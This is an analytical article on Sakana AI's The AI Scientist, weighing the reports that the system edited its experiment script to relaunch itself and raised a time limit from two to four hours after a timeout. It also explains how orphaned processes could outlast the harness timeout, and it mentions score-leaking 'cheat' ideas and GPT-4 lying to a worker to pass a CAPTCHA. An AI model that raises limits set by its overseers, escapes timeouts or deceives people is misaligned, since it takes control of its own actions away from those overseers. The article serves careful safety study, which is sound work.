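# The Sakana AI Scientist and its edits to extend its time limits

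## What The AI Scientist was and how it ran experiments

The AI Scientist is a software pipeline that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do machine learning research, from the first idea to a finished paper. When its developers released it in August 2024, they also reported some behaviour they had not expected. In one run, the model rewrote an experiment so that the program kept launching itself (the relaunch edit). On at least one other occasion, an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster (the timeout edit). Readers have since disagreed about whether this was an AI system getting around a constraint or a coding assistant making a bad fix to a file it had been told to change.

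Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built the system with Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford and with Jeff Clune and Cong Lu at the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, the main prompts and the settings. The developers ran the pipeline with four language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were available only through their makers' paid online interfaces, while anyone could download DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama-3.1 405b. The name "The AI Scientist" refers to the system of prompts and programs, which could use any of the four models.

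Sakana AI said each paper cost about $15 to produce. Lu and colleagues divided the total cost by the number of papers and got $10 to $15, but costs varied widely. On one topic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 38 papers for about $250, and DeepSeek Coder produced 31 for about $10. Most of the money went on language-model fees. The experiments cost very little, which the developers attributed to the constraints they had imposed to limit spending. The limit on running time was presumably one of these.

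### From template to paper

Every run started from a template, a small folder of code that a person had written. Weights & Biases' *The AI Scientist*, a hands-on account from a company that makes software for tracking experiments, lists the folder's contents: a script that runs an experiment (experiment.py), a script that draws the graphs (plot.py), some starter ideas, instructions for the language model and the style files for a conference paper.

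Lu and colleagues used three templates. The first trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the next character in Shakespeare and two other bodies of text. The second trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on simple two-dimensional shapes, including a dinosaur. The third was for studying grokking, a puzzling effect in which some networks start to get unseen problems right long after they have fitted the problems they trained on. The developers kept all three small to save computing power. Training a small network on Shakespeare, for example, is a classic exercise that finishes within minutes.

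Starting from the template, the model proposed ideas, scored each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped any that a search of the academic database Semantic Scholar showed to be too close to published work. The pipeline then ran experiments, and the model wrote a paper section by section. Finally, an automated reviewer running on GPT-4o graded the paper as a conference referee would.

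### The experiment stage

The edits occurred in the experiment stage. The harness, the outer program that ran this stage, first prompted the model to plan its experiments. The prompt included the idea's title, a description of the proposed experiment and the baseline results, which were the scores the unmodified template had already produced. The model could use up to five runs. For an idea about network size, for example, the plan might list five sizes to try.

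The AI Scientist then made its first change to experiment.py. A language model outputs text and cannot edit files by itself, so the developers used Aider, an open-source coding assistant that shows the model the relevant files, takes its reply and writes the changes to disk. Aider was good by the standards of the time. With the best models then available, it resolved 18.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub.

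Once Aider had saved the edit, the harness ran the script and waited. If the script finished, the harness passed the results back to the model, which wrote notes on them in the style of a lab journal, revised its plan and edited the script for the next run. The model had the history of earlier steps in its context throughout. After the last run, it edited plot.py to draw the figures and added a description of each to the notes, because the writing stage would have only those notes and figures to work from.

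Scripts often did not finish. When one crashed or ran out of time, the harness returned the error to Aider "to fix the code", as Lu and colleagues put it, and then tried again. A timeout therefore reached the model in the same way as a typo or a missing file, as a fault in the code to fix. Unlike a missing file, which has one obvious fix, a timeout can be fixed either by making the program do less, which is what the developers wanted, or by giving it more time.

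The same loop also made repairs that pleased the researchers. They had forgotten to create the output folder in the grokking template, and each run that produced a paper caught the resulting error and fixed it, though nobody had requested that repair either.

The published settings are these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Experiments per idea | up to 5 |
| Attempts per experiment | 4 |
| Timeout for each experiment | 7,200 seconds (two hours) |
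| Timeout for plotting | 600 seconds (ten minutes) |

A timeout is a limit on how long a program may run. When it expires, the program keeping time stops the one still running. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the two-hour figure and the five experiments. The number of attempts is slightly ambiguous, because both papers also mention up to four *re*-attempts, which would make five tries in all.

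A single idea could use up to forty hours of computing, with five experiments, four attempts at each and two hours per attempt. In practice, a batch of about fifty ideas took roughly twelve hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. If each idea had one processor to itself, it used less than two processor-hours on average, including the writing. Experiments must therefore rarely have reached a two-hour limit. However, these are the settings of the final experiments, and the edits may date from earlier runs with different limits.

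Failures were common. Across the three templates and four models, 515 ideas passed the novelty check and 317 of them, about three in five, completed their experiments. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the best papers, completed 38 of 49 on diffusion but only 20 of 50 on language modelling. Weights & Biases had similar trouble on a second topic, where the system could not complete all its steps, though it got further with a more detailed template. The repair loop must therefore have run many times, giving the model many chances to produce a strange edit. The edits that drew attention came from this large pool, so it is hard to infer a settled tendency from them without knowing how often they occurred.

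### The experiment script and the harness

Two programs take part in every experiment, and much of the argument about the timeout edit depends on keeping them apart.

The experiment script, experiment.py, loaded the data, built the network, trained it and saved the results. The model was responsible for changing this file, and could change it substantially. In one diffusion project, it replaced the template's single network with two parallel networks and a third that weighted their outputs.

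The harness sends the prompts, starts the script, collects the results or the error, and stops the script if it runs out of time. In a copy of the code that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, the harness for this stage is a separate file, perform_experiments.py, outside the template folder. The copy has other files for generating ideas, writing papers and reviewing them. The procedure that Lu and colleagues describe does not call for the model to edit the harness.

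The experiment script and the harness are easy to confuse because both can involve timing. The language-modelling script measured how long training took and saved the figure with the other results, but this measurement did not limit the run. The harness enforced the two-hour timeout from outside the script. It started the script as a separate program, kept its own clock and ended the script when the time ran out. If the model had added a four-hour limit to experiment.py, the harness would still have ended the script after two hours, because the harness's limit was not set in the script.

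A script can also contain its own time limit, such as an instruction to leave the training loop after thirty minutes. The model had instructions to rewrite the code containing such a limit, so it could raise the limit with an ordinary edit, whether or not the template's writer would have approved. That is considerably different from going outside its task to disable a timer that its supervisors run. Sakana AI wrote in its launch post that the system tried to "modify its own code", which could describe either case.

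A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or use, such as files, network connections, memory, disk space or the number of programs running at once. A harness with a timeout limits only how long the script can run. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their system had "minimal direct sandboxing", so in most other respects an experiment script could do whatever the machine allowed.

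### What the model was not learning

The experiments consisted largely of training the small neural networks in the templates. The language model that wrote the code was already trained, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, did not change. The developers could not have altered the weights of Claude Sonnet 3.5 or GPT-4o, which they could access only through an online interface, and they describe no step that updates the weights of the other two models. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the system "uses existing foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models of this kind.

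Only text carried over from one step to the next: error messages, results, notes and the record of earlier edits. In the original design, this text could also include the reviewer's scores, which the model would read before proposing its next ideas. For the published experiments, the developers left out this feedback and generated ideas without waiting for reviews, so that they could run more work in parallel. A successful edit therefore did not make the model more likely to try the same thing in a later project. If the model had a habit of loosening limits, the habit came from its earlier training at the company that made it.

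### Three terms from AI safety

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal statement of a task without achieving what its designer intended, as when a pupil who has to hand in a thousand words pastes the same paragraph ten times. The AI Scientist produced a possible case in the language-modelling template, where a good score was supposed to mean good prediction of the next character. A few of its ideas let information about the coming characters leak into the prediction, and the score improved only because of this. Lu and colleagues write that these ideas "effectively cheat". The word "effectively" is appropriate because this kind of leak is also a common programming mistake, and the score would be the same either way.

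Reward hacking is a type of specification gaming in which a system exploits a reward or score that it is trained to increase. The experiment stage had no such reward, so any explanation of the timeout edit as reward hacking would have to involve the rewards used to train the language model before Sakana AI used it.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. The term probably came up because extra running time is a resource, and a program that restarts itself does, in a sense, continue to operate. But the thesis is about agents that seek such things for what they can do with them, and a script that relaunched itself because of a misunderstanding would also fill the machine with copies.

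## What the developers reported, from 2024 to 2026

The developers described the edits twice in August 2024, in their paper and in the launch post, and twice more in 2026. The four accounts agree on the main events but differ on which file the model changed, why it made the changes and how the relaunch ended.

### The list in the 2024 paper

Lu and colleagues reported the edits among the system's limitations near the end of the 2024 paper, in two paragraphs headed "Safe Code Execution". The first covers four kinds of behaviour.

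One edit made the experiment file relaunch itself. In a single run, the model added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that started the file again. Each new copy contained the same call and started another copy. The number of Python processes (running programs written in Python) grew out of control, and eventually somebody had to intervene by hand.

In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint at every update step. A checkpoint is a copy of a network partway through training, from which a researcher can resume later. Training even a small network often takes thousands of updates, so people normally save checkpoints only now and then. This run's checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

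The developers wrote that "in some cases", when experiments ran past their time limit, the model tried to edit the limit to extend it by an arbitrary amount.

Finally, the model occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote. Lu and colleagues thought this added to the safety concerns but did not explain why. Presumably they worried that an imported library can do whatever the script can, and that nobody on the team had checked the library.

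Of these four behaviours, only the timeout edit, as the developers describe it, was aimed at a limit. They mention no storage limit that the checkpoints got around, and saving a network thousands of times does not help an experiment finish. The relaunch could have been an attempt to get more running time, but Lu and colleagues did not claim that it was. In their only sentence about what these behaviours mean for AI safety, directly after the timeout edit, they call bypassing the experimenters' constraints "creative" and write that it has potential implications. For support, they cite a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by mutation and selection and have often surprised the people running them.

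The developers mostly treated the episode as a problem of weak isolation. They recommended running the system in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. They also described benefits of the freedom that weak isolation gave the model. Their examples were a missing folder that the model created in the grokking template and some plots and results that surprised them.

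### The motive in the launch post

Sakana AI retold two of the four behaviours, the relaunch edit and the timeout edit, in a section of its launch post called "The AI Scientist Bloopers". The post is less detailed than the paper on almost every point, but it adds a motive. Sakana AI wrote that the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success", for example by "modifying and launching its own execution script!", and attributed the same purpose to it in a summary near the top of the post. In the paper, the developers had described what the model did and what they would have preferred, but not why it did it.

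The motive fits the timeout edit fairly well, because "success" most naturally means completing the experiment, and more time makes that more likely. It fits the relaunch edit badly, although Sakana AI seems to have had that edit in mind. A script that keeps calling itself never finishes, so the edit ruined the run. The model may still have expected the edit to help, as programmers often do with fixes that make things worse. But Sakana AI did not argue for this reading and offered only pictures of the code.

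The post also referred readers to the paper for the AI safety implications and an "in depth" discussion of sandboxing, but the paper's passage on safe code execution consists of only the two paragraphs described above. The post's tone is unclear, because the word "bloopers" suggests harmless mistakes, while a system that alters its own script to improve its chances sounds worrying.

### Two more accounts in 2026

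The journal Nature published the team's second paper in March 2026. It covers the original system and a newer version that writes its own starting code without a template. In the main text, Lu and colleagues list common failures such as naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations, but they don't list the edits to the time limits. Most of the discussion of ethical concerns is in the supplement.

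In the supplement to the preprint, Lu and colleagues repeated the 2024 passage almost sentence for sentence, with all four behaviours and the same remark about AI safety. The few changes are small but worth noting:

- They no longer specify that the model wrote the relaunch edit in the experiment file.
- They no longer mention the manual intervention.
- They added a limit on processes to their recommendations, which would address the relaunch directly.
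- The novel plots, which the model had produced "occasionally" in 2024, now appeared "often".

The wording is so close that the passage almost certainly describes the 2024 incidents, not new ones. It does not distinguish between the two versions of the system, and it leaves unclear whether the newer models behind the template-free version ever tried to extend that version's own limit of one hour per experiment.

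The fourth account is in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their developers, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. It records cases that had mostly circulated as informal anecdotes. It largely leaves out tests designed to see whether a model would misbehave, and favours cases where the behaviour turned up during unrelated research. The AI Scientist is a good example because its developers were trying to produce papers. They had not designed the experiments to tempt the model into changing a timeout, or to measure how often it did so.

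The story appears in the collection under the heading "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints". Its account of the edits is mostly a quotation from the developers, and several sentences in the quotation match the launch post nearly word for word. The developers add that the model had a two-hour budget for running code, describe the edits as "sneaky ways to run code for longer", and write that the relaunch ended in a crash. They also call such attempts "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability, but worry about what a more devious agent might try.

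Dharna and colleagues reproduce the pictures of the code with new captions. According to one caption, the model changed the timeout from two hours to four after hitting the limit. Two hours is also the timeout in the published settings, which makes it somewhat more likely that this edit came from runs with the final settings rather than from earlier tests.

The collection's closing discussion goes further than the developers do in the quotation. It says that a model can "explicitly lie or cheat to achieve its goals", and one of its examples is The AI Scientist giving itself more time by modifying "its own testing constraints". The other example is GPT-4, which, with extensive human guidance, lied to a worker by claiming to be a blind human so that the worker would help it past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. None of the four accounts of The AI Scientist describes the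 model lying about an edit or hiding one. Even "sneaky" is a strange word for its edits, because the developers could open and read the changed file.

### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Where the model made the relaunch edit | How the relaunch ended | How often the timeout edit occurred | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 paper | "the experiment file" | Manual intervention | "In some cases" | None given |
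| Sakana AI, 2024 launch post | "its own execution script" | Script "endlessly calling itself" | "In another case" | To increase its chance of success |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 supplement | Not specified | Uncontrolled increase in processes | "Sometimes" | None given |
| Dharna and colleagues, 2026 collection | "its own execution script", but "the experiment script" in a caption | Crash | "In another case" | To run for longer and increase its chance of success |

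The accounts may differ only in wording about which file was edited. "Execution script" could mean experiment.py, which the model was supposed to change, or the harness, which it wasn't. The 2024 paper and the 2026 caption both place the relaunch edit in the experiment script, and no other account contradicts them, so it is much more likely that the model made that edit in the file it was supposed to change.

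The timeout edit is harder to place. The developers wrote that the model edited "the code" or "its own code", and none of the four accounts names the file. Dharna and colleagues write that the system sometimes targeted "the evaluation sandbox itself", which sounds like something outside the experiment script. But they use the phrase to introduce both edits, and their own caption puts one of the two in the experiment script. It is not good evidence about the other. (Whether there was a sandbox at all is a separate dispute.)

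It is also unclear whether the timeout edit worked. The developers consistently wrote that the model "tried" or "attempted" to extend the limit, and they did not report that any experiment ran past two hours as a result. Other wording implies that the edit succeeded. "Bypassing" a constraint and "breaks out" both normally mean getting past it, and Dharna and colleagues' discussion describes the model as giving itself more time. "Tried" and "attempted" are probably more reliable, because they appear in the sentences that describe the event itself.

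The accounts of how the relaunch ended could all be true. The copies might have multiplied until the machine ran short of memory and programs began to crash, and somebody then cleaned up by hand, but this is a guess. It matters somewhat in practice whether the script crashed by itself, which would have limited the damage, or a person had to stop it. In the second case, neither the machine nor the harness had stopped it in time, and a similar run with nobody watching could have gone on for longer. The developers do not mention whether the two-hour timeout had any effect.

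### How often it happened

All four accounts place the relaunch edit in one run. The two papers by Lu and colleagues describe more than one timeout edit, but the launch post and the 2026 quotation describe only one. The post and the quotation both use "occasionally" for the general tendency and then give the same two examples. None of the accounts gives a count.

Under the published settings, the 515 ideas in the final experiments could have led to at most about ten thousand runs of an experiment script. The true number was certainly far lower, because many ideas failed early and many scripts worked the first time. "Some cases" might mean three timeout edits among thousands of runs, or that the model extended the timeout most times an experiment exceeded it. The second would be a much more interesting finding. Telling which is true would require knowing how many experiments hit the limit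 and what the model did each time.

The developers probably had the files they needed to count the cases. In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that they stored copies of all files when they executed them, so that others could reproduce the results. They should therefore have had a copy of any script with an altered time limit, at least if the harness then ran it. Counting the cases would have been tedious, and the team had no particular reason to do it in August 2024, when the edits were a side issue in a long paper about automating research.

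The accounts also do not identify which of the four language models made the edits, attributing them all to "The AI Scientist" or "the AI". If one model made all the timeout edits, its training might explain them. If all four models made them, the prompts or the design of the repair loop would be a more likely explanation. The accounts do not identify the template or the research idea either, so a reader cannot use the published results to work out which model it was.

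### Whether the later accounts are independent

Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both the 2024 paper and *AI Finds A Way*, so at least two of "the authors" are also among "us" when *AI Finds A Way* introduces the quotation with "The authors noted to us". In a list of sources at the end, Dharna and colleagues disclose that Sakana AI had already described some of the story's details and that Cong Lu provided new ones. They count it among their 16 new stories because of those new details.

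Cong Lu was well placed to know, since he started and co-led the project and had the idea of using coding assistants such as Aider to carry out experiments, according to the statement of contributions in the team's 2026 preprint. Chris Lu, who built the first working system and led the development of the template-based version, is not an author of the collection. Asking the people who did the work is a sensible way to correct a story that has changed in retelling, and it may well have produced accurate details here, but it cannot catch mistakes the developers themselves made in 2024, such as a wrong guess about why the model did something. The four accounts show that the team has told a fairly consistent story, but they should not count as four separate confirmations.

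The purpose of the collection probably also affected how the developers told the story. In their public call for stories, Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They present the collection as a sequel to the earlier one about evolutionary algorithms, which the 2024 paper cited when it raised the implications for AI safety. The two collections also share authors. The developers had this kind of story in mind from the beginning, so it is not surprising that the 2026 version reads more like one.

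There is little reason to doubt that the edits happened, because the developers volunteered the information even though a script that fills a machine with copies of itself is slightly embarrassing for the people who ran it. The 2024 paper is probably the best of the four accounts of the events, since the team wrote it soonest afterward and it is the most specific about the relaunch. The claims about motive are weaker because they go beyond what the developers report having observed. The change from two hours to four did not appear in writing until 2026, but Sakana AI had published a picture of the edit with the launch post, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's memory.

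## What the prompts, code and screenshots show

The developers' accounts leave unclear which file the timeout edit changed and what the model was trying to do with either edit. The prompt that began the experiment stage and the two screenshots in Sakana AI's launch post, where the model's explanations appear beside its code, show that both edits were made in experiment.py. They also make the relaunch look much more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to get more computing time. The timeout edit is less clear, partly because its screenshot doesn't match any of the logs that the developers released.

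### The experiment prompt

Lu and colleagues printed the prompt in an appendix. It is eleven sentences long, and the harness filled in the details of each idea before sending it.

The first eight sentences of the prompt contain the idea, the baseline results and a request that the model plan its runs. The model may use fewer runs than the maximum and does not have to rerun the baseline.

The last three sentences explain how the code will run. The developers wrote that each time the model finished a change, "we will run the command", which they gave as `python experiment.py --out_dir=run_i`, with i standing for the number of the run. They added in capitals that the proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT" and must not need any additional arguments (settings typed after a program's name). The model could then move to the next item on its list.

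The developers used "we" to mean the harness. They presumably used capitals because the harness always ran the same command, so a script that needed extra settings would have failed.

The prompt limits the number of runs but not how long a run may take. It does not mention the two-hour timeout, a harness, or any part of experiment.py that the model should leave alone. In the language-modelling template, the baseline results included the training time, so the model could have estimated how long an experiment would last, but not whether it would exceed the limit.

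In the prompt for generating ideas, the developers told the model that it would not have "any additional resources or datasets". This is the closest thing to a rule about resources, but it was a hint about which ideas were feasible, and it does not mention time either.

Lu and colleagues describe the prompts printed in their paper as representative and refer readers to the code for the full list. The experiment prompt has the same wording in a user's notes on the harness file *perform_experiments.py*, so the developers do not seem to have shortened it for the paper. The model also received Aider's instructions for editing files. A pseudonymous commenter looked through both these and the developers' own prompts and found nothing about the timeout.

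The developers knew that the wording of a prompt could cause odd behaviour. An early version of the writing prompt required every paper to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. When the model had no such results, it sometimes invented a whole table of them. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling it to include only results it had observed. They could have added a similar instruction about time limits to the experiment prompt, but the published version has none, so it is hard to call the timeout edit disobedience.

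### The two screenshots

The timeout screenshot includes the line "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds". The model responded that it needed to modify experiment.py and proposed to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". It then edited a time check in the script, raising the limit from two hours to four.

Run 2 was probably the second experiment on the model's list, because the pipeline numbers the baseline as run 0. The harness normally moved on only after an experiment had finished, so run 1 must have fitted within the limit and given the model at least one example of a short enough experiment.

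The relaunch screenshot shows that the model added a call to os.system, a Python function that passes a command to the operating system. The model wrote that this would "ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes".

In these few words, the model named the file that the timeout edit changed, which was the file the prompt had told it to work on. The developers had already said that the relaunch edit was in the same file, so the launch post's phrase "its own execution script" was at best a loose description.

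The model's stated reasons are weaker evidence about its purpose, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at an edit. But nobody has published better evidence, and the stated reasons are mundane. In the timeout case, the model described the limit as a technical problem with a technical fix. In the relaunch case, the stated reason was to continue with its list, with no mention of needing more time, although Sakana AI presented that edit as the system's attempt to increase its chance of success.

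### A reconstruction from the released code

The pseudonymous commenter compared the screenshots with the code that the developers had released and concluded that Sakana AI had described both edits wrongly.

The commenter noted that in the released code, the model apparently cannot modify the harness file that contains the two-hour timeout, and perhaps cannot see it. The timeout screenshot shows an edit to experiment.py, and the code in it looks nothing like the harness's timeout. It compares the current time, from Python's time.time(), with a variable called og_t0.

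The same variable name occurs in the released templates, in code that measures training time, but none of those templates uses it to stop a run. The commenter therefore suggested that an earlier template had contained a time limit based on og_t0, alongside the network training and the other code the model was allowed to change, and that the model had raised this limit. If so, the system had changed part of an experiment, which was its job, and had not modified "its own code" in any interesting sense.

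The commenter also found no instruction or code comment that marked the timeout as special. There might have been one next to the original timer, which is not in the released code.

The commenter thought the relaunch edit was simpler. The developers meant that an outside program would run the command, so the model didn't need to, but they did not explain this clearly. The model took the sentence to mean that its change should cause the command to run. The line in capitals made this worse. It meant that the new code must be compatible with the command, but "use this command format" sounds like an instruction to issue the command, which is what the model did.

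Neither screenshot matched anything in the released experiment logs, so the commenter opened an issue on the project's GitHub page asking the developers to clarify. The developers' two accounts from 2026 do not resolve the question, and Dharna and colleagues still present both screenshots as changes to the system's "own execution scripts".

The lack of a matching log is a little surprising, because Sakana AI said it was releasing "full experimental results" along with the code. The edits may have come from failed projects that the team did not upload, or from development runs with an earlier version of the template.

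### Testing the reconstruction

The explanation of the relaunch edit is convincing. Programming instructions often use "we" to mean the reader, as in "now we run the script". A model that interpreted the prompt this way would treat running the command as part of its task, and its stated reason fits this interpretation well.

Even on this reading, it was a bad edit. The next experiment on the list needed new code, and a copy of the script that started automatically would only have rerun the old code, unless the model had also written the later experiments into it. The misreading is less likely if the model made the edit after run 1 had finished, because it could then see from the history of earlier steps that the command ran without its help.

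On the timeout edit, the commenter is almost certainly right about the file, and right that nobody had forbidden the change. But the model had been told there was a limit, in a message saying that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds. It had no information about who had set the limit or why, and no way to ask, because the harness would respond to anything it wrote by running the script again. A careful human assistant in that position would probably have shortened the experiment, or at least recorded the higher limit in the notes.

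The timeout message also fits poorly with the commenter's supposition that the developers had implemented timeouts differently at the time, inside the script. A script that stops itself would not normally report that "Run 2" had timed out. The message sounds like it came from a supervising program, and 7,200 seconds is the harness's published limit. It is therefore likely that there were two limits, one in the harness and one in the script, and that the model changed the one in the script, which it could see.

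The limit inside the script could have come from an early template, as the commenter thought. The variable name og_t0, which comes from the developers' own timing code, supports this, as does the phrase "our imposed time limits" in the 2024 paper.

Alternatively, the model could have added the limit in an earlier attempt. It proposed to "add a mechanism to handle timeouts", which is an odd suggestion if the script already had one. An obvious mechanism would be a check that exits the training loop after 7,200 seconds, and og_t0 was already available to measure from. If the run then timed out again, the model might have raised the number. Dharna and colleagues write that the AI "doubled down" on changing the timeout, which could mean that this was its second try, or could just be a pun on going from two hours to four.

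A developer might also have copied the harness's value into the script so that a long experiment would stop by itself and save its results before the harness ended it. This precaution works only if the script's limit is shorter than the harness's. If both are 7,200 seconds, the harness always ends the experiment before the script can, because the harness's clock starts before the script has loaded its data.

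A limit measured from og_t0 would fit the harness even less well in the final language-modelling template. That script trains five networks in a row, three on Shakespeare from different random starting points and one on each of the other two texts. It records a separate training time for each text, so its timer apparently restarts with each network. A two-hour limit for each network would allow the whole script up to ten hours. Whoever wrote the check either did not think hard about the harness or wrote it for a template that trained only one network. The first possibility slightly suggests that the model wrote the check, and the second that it came from an early template.

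I don't strongly favor any of these origins for the inner limit, but it matters which is correct. If the developers wrote the limit, the model tried to loosen a restriction they had chosen. If the model wrote it, raising it didn't bypass any restriction, though the model may have believed it did. The developers could probably settle this by comparing their stored copies of the script.

### Raising the wrong limit: an illustration

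Suppose an experiment needs three hours (10,800 seconds), and both the script and the harness have limits of 7,200 seconds. The harness ends the first attempt after two hours. The model then raises the script's limit to 14,400 seconds, or four hours, but the harness still ends the second attempt after two. If the model changes nothing else, the third and fourth attempts end the same way, and the project has used eight hours of computing without a result.

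If the model had instead cut the work by just over a third, the second attempt would have taken slightly less than 7,200 seconds and succeeded. The outcome is different if the script's limit is the only one:

| Repair after the first timeout | Limit only in the script | Limits in both script and harness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the script's limit to 14,400 seconds | Succeeds after 5 hours in total | Fails after 8 hours in total |
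| Cut the work by just over a third | Succeeds in under 4 hours in total | Succeeds in under 4 hours in total |

If the harness already had its own limit, the timeout edit could not have given the experiment more time. This would explain why the developers wrote only that the model "tried" to extend the limit. It would also mean that the model had misidentified what was stopping it.

The repair that the developers wanted would make the new network hard to compare with the baseline. The network would train for a third fewer steps, while the baseline had trained for the full number, and the prompt said that the model did not need to run the baseline again. A researcher might reasonably prefer more time to a weaker comparison and would usually ask for it, but the pipeline had no step for making that request.

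### How a relaunching script multiplies: an illustration

The growth in the number of processes depends on how the script starts the next copy. By default, os.system is a blocking call, so the calling program waits until the command has finished. Suppose each copy trains for ten minutes and then starts another as its last action. After ten minutes, the original is waiting for the second copy. After twenty, both are waiting for the third. Just before the two-hour limit, there are twelve copies, eleven waiting and one training.

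Each new generation therefore adds one waiting process. The waiting copies do little computing, but they may still hold memory, including on the graphics processor, so the machine can run out of memory while only one copy is working. The growth would be much faster if the model put the call at the top of the script, because each copy would then start another before doing any training. At one new copy every two seconds, there would be 3,600 within two hours if the machine could hold them.

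If a script contains several blocking calls, each copy at first starts only one more, because the first call never returns and the script never reaches the second. But if a copy crashes, its parent stops waiting, moves on to its next call and starts a new chain. Non-blocking calls let the script continue without waiting, so the copies multiply from the start. If the language-modelling script made such a call each time it trained one of its five networks, every copy would start five more. The totals below count all the copies started so far, including the original.

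| Generations after the original | One blocking call | Two non-blocking calls | Five non-blocking calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 156 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 3,906 |

Lu and colleagues describe an "uncontrolled increase in Python processes", which could refer to any of these patterns. The screenshot shows a call to os.system, so the slow, blocking pattern is the most likely, unless the model set the command to run in the background.

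The harness's timeout would not have stopped the copies. The released code starts outside programs with subprocess.run, another standard Python function. When its time limit expires, the function ends the program it started, but on Linux it does not end any other programs which that program started. In the ten-minute example, the harness would end the original script after two hours and leave the eleven copies running. The newest would finish training, start a twelfth, and so on.

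The harness would then report a timeout to the model and try again. If the model left the call in place, each attempt would leave another chain behind. After four attempts and eight hours there would be 116 leftover copies (47 from the first attempt, 35 from the second, 23 from the third and 11 from the fourth), assuming that the machine had enough memory and did not slow down. This buildup would help explain why somebody eventually had to intervene by hand.

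The relaunch edit was useless for getting the experiment more time. The original script might have finished its training within ten minutes, but it could not exit while it waited for its copies, so the harness would have counted it as still running and eventually as timed out. The leftover copies, however, could run past the limit indefinitely. Of the two edits, the relaunch was therefore the one that could have escaped the released harness's timeout, though nothing in the model's explanation suggests that this was the edit's purpose.

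### Independent reruns

Several people outside the team have run the released system, and none reported seeing a relaunch edit or a timeout edit. However, most of their experiments probably never reached the time limit, so they were a poor test of whether the system makes such edits.

In *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, from August 2024, 大嶋 of the Japanese company Jizai described the most useful rerun, which used the language-modelling template with GPT-4o. 大嶋 had a slow graphics processor, and the harness stopped experiments because they took too long. If the script trained three networks on Shakespeare, as Lu and colleagues say, the baseline's training times add up to about 8,900 seconds, so even the unmodified template would have exceeded the 7,200-second limit on that machine.

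大嶋 watched the model struggle with ordinary errors, such as missing arguments and arrays of the wrong shape, but did not mention any attempt to extend the time limit. The model did keep installing new libraries, a behaviour the developers had also listed, so 大嶋 advised readers to run the system in a container.

The successful experiments in this rerun also show that a script could easily fit within the time limit. The research idea was to train the network on shorter stretches of text at first and longer ones later. In the first experiment, this cut the total training time by 48%, to about 4,600 seconds, but made the predictions slightly worse. A similar change would have fixed a timeout, though the model had not made this one for that purpose.

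大嶋 dealt with the timeouts by raising the limit, and the post recommends changing 7,200 seconds to something like 21,600, or six hours, in the settings of the released code. The model had attempted the same kind of fix, but 大嶋 owned the experiment and changed the limit that actually applied. Raising a timeout is a normal response to slow hardware, and a language model would have seen many examples of it in its training data.

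Weights & Biases used a template that simulates the spread of an infectious disease with differential equations. Such a simulation usually takes far less computing than training a neural network, so it was unlikely to reach a two-hour limit. The company repeated Sakana AI's description of the edits but did not report seeing any itself.

The largest reruns used a template for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan ran eight experiments with GPT-4o on a laptop, and three failed because of programming or execution errors. Papoyan also summarises an earlier study by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve runs crashed because of coding errors. Papoyan's complete research cycles took about three hours each, including the writing, so a typical cycle could include at most one experiment that reached the two-hour limit.

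Neither Papoyan nor Beel and colleagues were looking for edits of this kind, and the measurements Papoyan reports would probably not have revealed them. Papoyan counted a run as a failure if it ended in an uncaught Python error, and measured how much of the code changed between versions. At most 0.3% of the characters changed in Papoyan's runs, and about 8% on average in Beel and colleagues'. But either edit could be present in a script that had hardly changed, since changing 7,200 to 14,400 alters only a few characters and a relaunch takes a single line.

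Even if both studies had checked every script, finding no cases in twenty runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in seven. The developers reported only one relaunch in a project with hundreds of ideas, so twenty runs would probably not include one.

The absence of timeout edits is slightly more informative. The released templates contain no time limit, so the reruns could not have reproduced the original edit in the same form if it raised a limit in an early template. If the model had added the limit itself, it could have done so again whenever an experiment timed out. 大嶋's experiments did time out, and the post describes no such edit, which is weak evidence that the limit came from an early template. However, the post is one person's informal account of runs with one model, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 or one of the others may have made the original edit.

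## How the system was isolated and which limits would have held

The developers have given two seemingly conflicting accounts of how The AI Scientist was isolated. In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that it had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" and blamed this for the unexpected behaviour. In the 2026 collection, they told Dharna and colleagues that the system had run code "within a controlled sandbox" and still made the edits. The second account is more worrying because it implies that the system found gaps in a sandbox meant to contain it.

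### Two descriptions of one sandbox

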